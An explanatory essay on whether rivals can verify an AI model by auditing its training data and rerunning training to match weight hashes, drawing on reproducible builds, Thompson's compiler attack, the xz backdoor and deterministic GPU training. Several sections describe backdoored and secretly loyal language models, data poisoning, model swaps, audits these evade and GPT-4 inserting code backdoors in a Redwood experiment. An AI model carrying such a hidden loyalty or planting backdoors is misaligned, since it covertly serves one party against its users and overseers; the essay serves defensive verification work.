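# Verifying a trained AI model by inspecting its training data and repeating its training

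## What is the proposal, and what would it have to show?

Verification by retraining is a proposed way for two parties who distrust each other to rely on the same AI model. Both inspect everything that went into the model, then repeat its training and check that the same model comes out. Rob Wiblin put the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin imagined the US State Department using a very capable model to work out how to coordinate with other countries, and asked how the Chinese government could come to trust it when the people who built it might have rigged it to favour one side.

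Wiblin suggested that both sides inspect all of the data and reinforcement behind the model for anything "sketchy", then train the model themselves and confirm that they get the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). He compared this to several parties reading a program's source code, compiling it and checking that their results agree. He also recognized that in many of the most important cases, one party won't want to hand over its data.

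Shulman thought this was "a bit too optimistic". People have planted vulnerabilities in open source projects, so exchanging the source code isn't enough. Even a history of every commit (a recorded change to the code) and team meeting might not be enough, though he agreed that such records help.

Earlier in the conversation, Shulman had said that the problem is hard when one country is well ahead in AI. The country that is behind can't easily judge the leader's model, and the leader may refuse to hand over the weights because they are much of its bargaining power. If AI is instead a mature technology that everyone knows how to build, each country can train its own AI adviser and ignore the other's.

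### How a model is made

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with a given text to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in a very long series of small steps.

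At step $t$ the program takes a batch of training data $B_t$ and measures how badly the current weights $w_t$ do on it, a number called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss. A component called the optimizer makes the move. The optimizer usually keeps running averages of earlier gradients, so it has a state $s_t$ of its own. One step is then

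$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, B_t),$$

where $U$ stands for the training code, its settings and any random choices it makes along the way. The final weights follow from the starting weights, the batches in their order, and $U$. This is why retraining can serve as a check at all: on paper there is nothing else for the weights to depend on. (On real machines the exact order of the arithmetic matters too.)

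Developers run this loop in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text, often trillions of tokens long, much of it from public websites. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, mostly from private sources. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and the updates make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The run itself generates these attempts, called rollouts, so an auditor can't ask for them in advance as they could for a dataset. People in the field usually call everything after pretraining "post-training".

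Most of the random choices in training are pseudo-random. A fixed algorithm generates them from one starting value, the random seed, so anyone with the seed can recreate the same initial weights and the same shuffling of the data. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state partway through training, so that they can resume after a crash. An auditor can start recomputing from a checkpoint. The code, ordered data, seeds, settings and checkpoints together make up the training transcript. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record, with the gradients, loss values and weights before and after every step, and expect storing it to create major bottlenecks.

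The parties need hashes to compare files this large. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share one. Two governments could therefore compare enormous weight files by reading 64 characters over the phone. But if even one weight differs by a rounding error, the hashes look as unrelated as those of two different models.

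Publishing a file's hash in advance commits the publisher to the file's contents without revealing them. If outsiders could guess the contents, the publisher first mixes in a secret random string so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it. A trainer that commits to its dataset in January can't hand over a cleaned-up version in June without being detected, but the commitment doesn't show whether the January dataset was any good.

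### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The proposal responds to the fear that someone has trained an unwanted behaviour into the model and that ordinary testing won't find it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or situation, such as a nonsense string that no tester would type. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target.

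A model with a secret loyalty has been deliberately made to advance one party's interests covertly while otherwise behaving normally. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that party the principal. The principal could be an adversary state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. The loyalty is secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users.

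*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the same researchers' summary of that paper, sorts such models by how widely the loyalty activates and how much freedom the model has in acting on it. At one extreme, a model inserts one specific vulnerability when it sees a password, behavior that is hard to tell apart from an ordinary backdoor. At the other, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

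Banerjee and Aarne add that the same poisoned data, planted in the same way, could produce a crude bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming in a stronger one. If so, an auditor can't assume that a dataset cleared for one model is safe for a more capable one.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models from the openly available Qwen-2.5 family to favour a principal under specific conditions. They describe these as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. Black-box auditors, who can question a model but can't see inside it, failed to tell these models from normal ones when given realistic access and information. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. This is good evidence that testing alone can miss a narrow loyalty, but it doesn't show that anyone can build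 the broad, self-directing kind, which Kwon and colleagues treat as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but expected this might change soon.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Kwon and colleagues cite the case to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like, whether or not anyone intended it.

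States have particular reasons to care. Shulman's example was a military contractor that can give its AI systems a code word, after which the US military works for Google or Microsoft instead. He said that someone who sabotaged a Boeing product would gain much less. Kwon and colleagues note that leading models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support operational targeting, so the dependence Shulman had in mind has begun.

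*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the domestic version. People who seize power have generally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the chance that they would refuse has been a safeguard. AI systems that do those people's jobs remove the safeguard if they are loyal to whoever is attempting the coup. The paper treats hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of the main routes by which a small group could take over, partly because loyal systems that help build later systems could pass the loyalty on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes the same risk in its example of a hidden goal, which is to advance one person's interests and spread the loyalty to other powerful AIs.

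So a government has to suspect others besides its foreign rival. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers, but they single out company executives for scrutiny because executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A hostile outsider could also have tampered with the model without the trainer's knowledge, so an audit between two states has to allow for an honest trainer as well as a dishonest one.

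### Three separate questions

When someone claims that retraining would let both sides trust a model, the claim bundles together three questions:

1. Did this process produce these weights?
2. Does the process contain anything planted?
3. Is the model now running the one that the parties audited?

A rerun tests whether the disclosed process produced the weights. The trainer hands over a transcript and the hash of its finished weights. The verifier runs the transcript on its own machines, hashes the resulting weights and compares the two hashes. Suppose the trainer showed the verifier a clean dataset but had trained on that dataset plus some poisoned examples. The rerun would leave those examples out, so the weights would differ and the hashes wouldn't match. To pass, the trainer has to disclose a process that does yield the weights, including anything planted that helped shape them. Without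 the rerun, the verifier could spend years reading data that had nothing to do with the model.

If the repeated run's weights don't match the original's, the result is harder to interpret. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training as developers normally run it is not deterministic, so two honest runs can produce different weights, and an auditor who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

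Even a perfect match doesn't rule out that someone planted something in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with an invented case, set in 2028, in which foreign operatives fill public code repositories with material that slips past an AI company's filters. The company trains on it, and the resulting coding agent writes exploitable bugs whenever it detects signs of an American software environment. Suppose we add an audit to this case. The company hands over every file in good faith, the verifier repeats the training without error, and all 64 characters match. Both parties now have a model with the same backdoor, because both trained on the same poisoned data.

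Something similar but milder seems to have happened already, although accounts differ. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, which let users get round its safety guardrails. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee wrote instead that Pliny had posted so many guardrail-breaking prompts on X that his name accidentally became a trigger in Grok 4. It would be unwise to rely on the details of either account, but in both, an outsider changed a model's behaviour through public text, without needing access to the developer.

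Finding a plant therefore requires other work, such as reading the data and code or examining the model itself. Kwon and colleagues judge that inspecting the content of training data is not enough on its own.

Whether the running model is the audited one depends on who holds the weights. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "model swap" for an attack in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Banerjee notes that this bypasses every defence that works on the data. A verifier can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the weights from its own rerun and running them on its own computers. The problem remains if the trainer hosts the model and the other side can only send it questions. A leader that sees its weights as bargaining power would probably insist on that arrangement.

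For hosted models, Banerjee and Aarne propose periodically checking the weights in use against a reference hash, ideally over a hardware-enforced channel, and requiring several parties to approve any new deployment. They also note that a hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator normally puts in front of every conversation. Someone could swap in a different prompt, and if the audited model has a backdoor that nobody noticed, the new prompt could contain its trigger.

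## What does access to source code prove in ordinary software?

Programmers already compile shared source code, the practice Wiblin uses as a comparison. They write a program as source code, which other programmers can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. Most people install binaries that somebody else compiled, so anyone who tampers with the machine that compiles them can add a flaw that people reading the source code won't see.

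Reproducible builds are the usual defence. Under the standard definition, given in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Holger Levsen works on reproducible builds for Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages.

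### How a rebuild works

For a Debian package, the check goes roughly like this:

1. Debian's build machine compiles the source and publishes the binary, along with a small file recording the exact versions of the compiler and other tools it used.
2. Someone else's machine, the rebuilder, downloads the same source and the same versions of the tools.
3. The rebuilder follows the same build instructions in an isolated environment.
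4. It compares its binary with the published one, either directly or by hash.

If the two builds match, whoever compiled the original added nothing during compilation, unless the same tampering affected both machines. Levsen urges other people to run rebuilders so that users don't have to trust only his.

Builds often fail to match even when nobody has tampered with them. Levsen's list of common causes consists mostly of timestamps, followed by the names of the folders used for the build. Removing these causes has taken Debian more than a decade and 4,347 bug fixes. In May 2026, rebuilders matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the Debian release then in preparation, and 95.6% of those in the existing stable release. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, also runs a stricter test that deliberately varies the build conditions to find packages whose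 output depends on them. By June 2026, 95.4% of forky's source packages had passed it.

Debian now enforces the standard. In May, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian would block new packages that don't reproduce and existing ones that stop reproducing. Gevers added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions, and older packages that have never reproduced can stay for now.

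Software is much less reproducible when its developers haven't put in this work. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study by Jens Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The researchers then wrote software to recognize differences that don't matter, and with it they could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the originals. This is useful, but a suspicious verifier has to accept the rules about which differences don't matter, which isn't necessary when the files are identical.

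Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The same report describes a study of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical. Missing dependencies (other software the build needs) caused most of the failures. An auditor who hopes to repeat a build in five years has to archive the tools as well as the source.

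Even a perfect match only connects a binary to its source. As Levsen puts it, insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a flaw that survives both a careful reading of the source and a successful rebuild. The compiler for the C programming language is itself written in C, and programmers compile the source of each new version with the old version. A flaw in the old binary can therefore pass into the new one without appearing in the source.

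His innocent example was a code for the vertical tab character, which C programmers write as `\v`. Suppose the compiler doesn't support this code yet. A programmer adds a line to the compiler's source giving `\v` the value 11, then compiles the source and installs the result. The installed compiler now supports the code, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The line no longer contains the number 11, but every compiler built from the source still gives `\v` that value.

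Thompson then used the same trick for a backdoor. He altered the compiler so that whenever it recognized the source of the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler put both alterations into the new compiler whenever it recognized its own source. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete the alterations from the source. All the source code would be clean, but compiling it would bring the backdoor back each time.

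Thompson really built this compiler. Some colleagues who copied it never found the backdoor, though they noticed that the compiler got bigger each time it compiled itself.

An ordinary rebuild wouldn't reveal this attack if every rebuilder used the same infected compiler, because they would all get the same infected login program and their hashes would agree. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that the same attack could be made at a lower level, in an assembler or in the hardware's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

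### Wheeler's reply

According to Wheeler, security researchers long presumed that nothing could counter this attack. He first published a countermeasure in a 2005 paper, then developed it into a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009). The method uses a second compiler with a different origin to test the suspect one.

Call the suspect compiler's binary $A$, its claimed source $s$, and the second compiler $T$. Write $A(s)$ for the binary that comes out when $A$ compiles $s$. The simplest case is a compiler that reproduces itself, so that $A(s) = A$. The tester then compiles the source twice:

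$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s),$$

and checks whether $Y$ is identical to $A$.

$X$ will normally differ from $A$ bit for bit, because $T$ translates programs in its own way. But if $A$ is clean, $X$ and $A$ both do what $s$ specifies. Two compilers that behave the same way should produce the same output from the same input, so $X(s)$ should equal $A(s)$, which is $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's alterations, $T$ doesn't add them when it compiles $s$, so $X$ is clean. $X$ then compiles $s$ into a clean $Y$, which doesn't match $A$.

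Wheeler claims that a match shows the binary corresponds to its source, provided that "certain other assumptions hold". $T$ has to compile $s$ correctly, $s$ has to give the same result every time an honest compiler translates it, and the computer running the test must not interfere. $T$ can contain backdoors as long as $s$ doesn't trigger them, and the defender can choose $T$ long after the attacker has finished. I think this makes the method well suited to rivals, since each could bring a compiler that the other didn't help make.

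In a mailing-list thread titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that even after checking the compiler, you eventually have to trust something without checking it. Wheeler answered that a tester can treat other components as part of the "compiler" and test them too. This extends the check a long way, but the tester must still trust whatever runs the test.

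Josefsson's *On Binary Distribution Rebuilds* raises a more practical difficulty. Debian's rebuilders use older binary packages as tools. Someone would have to rebuild those as well, then the packages that built them, and so on back through software more than 20 years old. Some of it no longer builds, and some of it is illegal to distribute. Another free system, GNU Guix, has gone furthest towards removing the problem. It builds a collection of more than 22,000 packages up from a single 357-byte program, which is small enough for a person to check by hand.

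Programmers now have good ways to show that a binary came from its source. The remaining problem is that somebody can put a flaw in the source itself, as happened in two well-documented cases.

### The hypocrite commits

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches (proposed changes) to the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system kernel that much of the internet runs on. They had designed the patches to introduce vulnerabilities, to see whether reviewers would notice. The researchers called the patches "hypocrite commits" because each one appeared to make a small improvement. They used two invented identities and didn't ask permission, reasoning that a warning would have made the maintainers more watchful.

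The researchers presented the experiment as evidence that such patches could get past review. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which investigated after the experiment became controversial in 2021, concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. If the board was right, ordinary code review caught the flaws. But nobody caught the deception, and the maintainers learned of it from the researchers' paper. Checking that the contributors were real people might have exposed it sooner, but a rival state could easily supply real people.

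A reproducible build would have been no use at all. Had a flawed patch gone in, every rebuilder would have compiled it faithfully.

Afterward, the maintainers no longer trusted the university's contributions, so they banned new ones and went back through years of earlier work. They reviewed 435 commits again and marked 39 for reversal. A faulty commit looks much the same whether its author was careless or malicious, and the maintainers couldn't tell which from the commit history. This problem is relevant to any audit between parties who distrust each other.

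### The xz backdoor

The attack on xz Utils nearly worked. Xz is a free program for compressing files, and many other programs use its code. On some Linux systems, one of these was the server for ssh, the standard way to log in to a remote machine.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to xz in late 2021. For more than two years the patches were useful, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers.

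The backdoor had two parts. The main part was disguised as damaged compressed test files in the project's public repository, the shared store of its source code and history. The script that extracted it and inserted it during compilation was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download, so anyone who compiled xz directly from the repository got a program without the backdoor.

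Jia Tan had made and signed those archives. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* describes how to check the signatures on Debian's xz packages. A signature can show that an archive came from the maintainer who signed it, but here that maintainer was the attacker. Rebuilding the package from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, so the rebuild would have matched too.

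A reader who compared the archive with the repository and followed up every difference would have found the extra script. But legitimate archives also differ from their repositories in many places. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, explains that they typically contain a lot of automatically generated files and copies of other projects' code, and that auditing all of them is "hard and boring work for humans". He considers two remedies: distributions could stop building from archives that differ from the repository, or developers could publish a recipe for deriving the archive from the repository so that others can repeat it.

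Researchers and distributions have since started building tools for this. Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, which compares the contents of a released package with the project's whole history to find the commit it came from. The usual method, which relies on version labels, worked for 85% of the 2,984 Python packages in the study, but auditors would have had to search 10.3 million commits for the rest. VCAligner reduced that number to under 65,000. It also separates files that exist only in the release, which would have included the xz script, from files that someone has changed.

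Debian's debaudit service checks the integrity of source packages. Giraud reported its launch in March 2026. One of its original checks compares Debian's copy of an archive with the one the developers published. That check alone would have passed xz, because the archive was compromised before it was published and the two copies would have matched.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor by luck in March 2024. He was measuring performance on a Debian test system and noticed that ssh logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the problem to the backdoor, which had not yet reached Debian's stable release. He wasn't auditing xz, and he might have missed a more efficient backdoor.

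Both cases support Shulman's point that a full history of commits isn't always enough. For two years, the history of xz mostly showed helpful work. Once Freund knew where to look, people used it to work out what Jia Tan had done and when.

### Can AI reviewers find everything?

Shulman went further in 2024, telling 80,000 Hours that if Windows had backdoors for the CIA, Russia and China couldn't buy a copy and be sure their security agencies would find every exploitable flaw in it. Finding even one, though, might be enough for them to stop trusting American software.

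AI has made it easier to search code for vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In July, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI exploited vulnerabilities to get onto the internet and break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state agency with models like these can search far more code than its human staff could in 2024. AI also seems particularly well suited to the tedious work of comparing archives with repositories.

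But I don't think this overturns Shulman's claim, because he was talking about finding every flaw. Suppose a product has $N$ serious flaws and a reviewer has an independent chance $p$ of finding each one. The chance of finding all of them is $p^N$, which is about 5% when $p = 0.99$ and $N = 300$. Real flaws aren't independent, and nobody knows $N$. When the reviewer stops finding flaws, there may be none left, or the remaining ones may be of a kind it can't see. Running the same model again does little to show which is true.

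A reviewing model is more likely to miss planted flaws than accidental ones, because an attacker with access to that model, or one like it, can privately test a backdoor and revise it until the model misses it. A model that finds 99% of accidental bugs might find far fewer of the flaws someone has tested against it. A verifier can improve its odds by using a reviewer the attacker has never had access to, for much the same reason that Wheeler's tester uses an outside compiler.

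Shulman described an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 tried to put backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers tested ways to get correct programs from the model without letting a backdoor through. They made some progress but didn't stop every backdoor.

More powerful review may also make a discovery harder to interpret. In Shulman's example, the buyer finds one flaw and walks away. Suppose instead that AI reviewers find hundreds of flaws in every large product, most of them honest mistakes. The buyer can still insist on repairs, but it can't infer much about the seller's intentions from finding a flaw, or from how many it finds.

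### Where the comparison with training data fails

An auditor can tell from a line of code what the computer will do, because the definition of the programming language fixes the line's meaning. The auditor may have to look up other parts of the program, and an attacker may have scrambled the code to make it hard to follow, as Jia Tan did. But once people looked at the xz script, they could work out what it did step by step. If Thompson had left his alteration in the compiler's source, anyone who read it would have seen the check for the login program.

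A training example doesn't say what the model will do. It is a piece of text, say a forum post or a solution to a programming exercise. In the simplest form of training, an example $z$ used at step $t$ changes the weights by

$$-\eta\,\nabla_w \ell(w_t, z),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The change depends on the current weights $w_t$, which depend on everything the model has already trained on. The same post can have a different effect at a different point in training. The behaviour of the finished model comes from an enormous number of these changes together, and nobody can read it off any one of them.

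An attacker might want a model to write slightly less secure code for one particular customer. The training data might then contain thousands of programs that mention the customer, with ordinary mistakes in somewhat more of them than usual. An auditor could read and fully understand every program and have no reason to object to any of them, because each mistake could be accidental. The auditor would need experiments to find out whether a given model would learn the bias, since reading the programs wouldn't show it.

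Training also has no equivalent of a correct compiler. A compiler is supposed to produce a binary that does what the source code specifies, and if it doesn't, the compiler has a bug. There is no such specification for how a model should behave after training on a trillion words. Once the hashes match in ordinary software, whatever a reviewer has learned from reading the source also holds for the binary, but a reviewer who has read all of a model's training data still knows much less about what the model will do, even if the hashes match.

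The comparison holds for the training program itself. The code that filters the data, computes the updates and scores the model's attempts is ordinary software, so reviewers can read it, compile it with tools they trust and search it for backdoors. Thompson's problem returns when an earlier model has written some of the training data, since traits of that model may pass to the new one without showing in the text. Wheeler's method doesn't apply directly, because it needs a second compiler that does the same job, and a second model asked to write the same training data would write something different.

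## Can a second party rerun the training and get the same weights?

A second party can reproduce a model's weights exactly, but usually only if the trainer prepared for this before training began. Researchers have done it with small models, even on different types of chip. Repeating most large training runs gives slightly different weights each time, and a verifier can't undo those differences afterwards.

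### Why two runs differ

The simplest reason a rerun can produce different weights is the random seed. Two runs that start from different random weights will finish with different weights, even if everything else is the same. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) treats both results as equally valid and concludes that recomputing a whole run can't serve as a check. That conclusion holds if the verifier picks its own seed, but the verifier can use the trainer's seed instead. The parties may still argue about who should have chosen it.

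The order of the data matters too, and fixing the seed doesn't always fix the order. Training systems use many programs, called workers, to load data at the same time, and the worker that finishes first may deliver its batch first. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes an industrial system where this caused identically configured runs to process their batches in different orders. A standard accuracy measure shifted by about 0.5% from run to run. Making the workers take turns, along with other changes to stabilize training, reduced the shift to about 0.13%.

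Most of the other causes come from arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This means that the order of an addition can change the answer. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

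In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the numbers a computer can store near $10^{20}$ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ changes nothing. In the second sum, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

The numbers in real training are less extreme, but the order of addition still affects the last digit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, then rounds the total to 16 bits. One order gives 23.375 and another gives 23.390625. The true total is almost exactly halfway between these two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum determines which way it rounds.

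Developers mostly train models on graphics processing units (GPUs). To multiply two large matrices, a GPU adds thousands of products for each entry in the result. It splits this work among thousands of threads that run at once, and a different split changes the order of the additions. Some GPU programs also let each thread add its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called atomic addition. The order then depends on which threads finish first, and can change between two runs on the same chip.

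People often gave this as the reason why a language model can answer the same question differently even when the operator has turned off its random choices. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the main cause was instead changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the company's claim that a forward pass, the computation that turns a text into predictions, usually contains no atomic additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

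In pretraining, the trainer sets the batch sizes, so a verifier can repeat them. But training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, races between threads make results differ between runs mainly in this pass.

Changing the chip or the software can change the order of the additions again. GPUs differ in memory and number of computing units, so the software divides the work differently on each type. It may also time several kernels before a run and pick the fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that identified this auto-tuning as a reason repeated computations differ. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) summarizes the official guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training framework. According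 to that guidance, a run with the right settings is repeatable on one platform and release, but PyTorch doesn't generally guarantee identical results across GPU types or versions.

Even the number of GPUs can change the result. Developers split large matrices across several GPUs and then add the partial results, so using four GPUs instead of eight changes the order of addition and therefore the sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order regardless of the number of GPUs.

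### How a rounding difference grows

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in one step carries over to the next. Suppose two runs differ by $\delta_0$ and each step multiplies the difference by $1 + a$. After $T$ steps the difference is

$$\delta_T = \delta_0 (1 + a)^T.$$

If two runs first differ by one part in ten million, about the precision of a 32-bit number, and the difference grows by 0.1% per step, it will be as large as the weights after about 16,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in the DeepSeek report, trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens, which takes at least 350,000 steps.

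The 0.1% is only an illustration, and real growth isn't this regular. But when Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on different types of GPU, with the same seed and software version, the weights grew further apart during training. The finished models had similar accuracy but could make very different predictions.

A rounding error can also make two runs diverge suddenly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its weights belong to separate subnetworks called experts. Each layer sends a token to only 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses. If two experts have almost the same score for a token, an error in the last digit can change which one the layer uses, and the two runs then update different weights.

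### Making two runs agree

Fixing the data order is fairly easy. *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (2022) describes a system that shuffles and numbers the examples before training, then writes them to files in that order. Training can resume from any point without changing the order, and a trainer could give a verifier the same files.

The trainer also needs deterministic kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. For one part of the backward pass, DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor on the GPU a separate place to store its subtotal, then added the subtotals in a fixed order. Hatta reports that in 2022 Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, including a commercial one, by recording and replaying the random choices and patching the operations whose results varied.

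This used to be slow, but the extra time has been falling, at least for running finished models. Thinking Machines released kernels that give the same result for any batch size. With them, the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B produced identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, but according to the forum thread, a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the extra time to about 34%, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report between 4% and 17% in *Detent*.

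Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request, including those whose answers don't need to be reproducible. They propose enforcing determinism only for the requests that need it. This could save a company money when serving customers, but it would help an auditor much less, because every step of a training run affects the final weights.

Deterministic kernels may still give different results on different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues solved this for small models by logging rounding decisions. The trainer computes each layer's output in 64-bit arithmetic and then rounds it to 32 bits. Usually, two GPUs disagree only in digits that the rounding removes. Occasionally, their results fall on opposite sides of the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers, so one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way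 it rounded whenever a result was close to halfway, and the auditor rounds the same way.

They tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 passes through 50,000 images, and by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The finished weights were identical for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types. With rounding but no log, the weights still drifted apart. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed to correct only about 20 numbers per step.

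A dishonest trainer could also exploit the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can try different rounding decisions and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Until then, an auditor has good reason not to announce its GPU in advance.

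Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a method that needs no log. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that wants customers to be able to train models on computers they don't trust. Its RepOps library makes different GPUs add in the same order. When multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$, each entry of the result is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{ik} B_{kj}.$$

The entries don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many of them at once, in any order. RepOps only requires the GPU to add the $K$ products within each entry one after another, from first to last. This made training a Llama model with a billion weights take 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on a T4, which has much less memory.

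Arun and colleagues point out that the log method fails if a rounding error reaches beyond the extra digits, and nothing guarantees that it won't. But their own version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues hadn't adapted their method to multiple GPUs either. Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, often with less precise numbers to save time and memory. Both groups ran their benchmarks entirely on Nvidia hardware, although Gensyn has a demonstration that compares some Llama models on a GPU and an ordinary processor. Rival states might well use chips from different manufacturers, which would be a harder test.

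### Finding where two runs diverged

When two runs don't match, parties that both use reproducible arithmetic can find out exactly where the runs first disagreed. Verde does this as follows:

1. Each party hashes its checkpoints, and a referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ.
2. Both parties repeat that interval and save checkpoints more often. They continue until they have narrowed the disagreement down to one training step.
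3. They hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step and find the first operation on which they disagree.
4. The referee checks the records for that operation and, if necessary, repeats it to see which party is right.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the parties have to repeat less than 6% of the training, since $\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{19}$. If the trainer had secretly added poisoned examples, the first disagreement would be in the first batch that contained one.

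Rival governments may not agree on a referee, but the final operation is small enough for an ordinary computer, so each government and anyone else they showed it to could run it. The guarantee requires at least one party to be honest, because if both report the same false result, there is no dispute to investigate.

### Exact repetition of large models

*DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels for large-scale training that reportedly keep results identical, bit for bit, across pretraining, post-training and inference, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek built them mainly to make debugging easier and training more consistent. This is encouraging for auditors because it means developers have their own reasons to make training reproducible.

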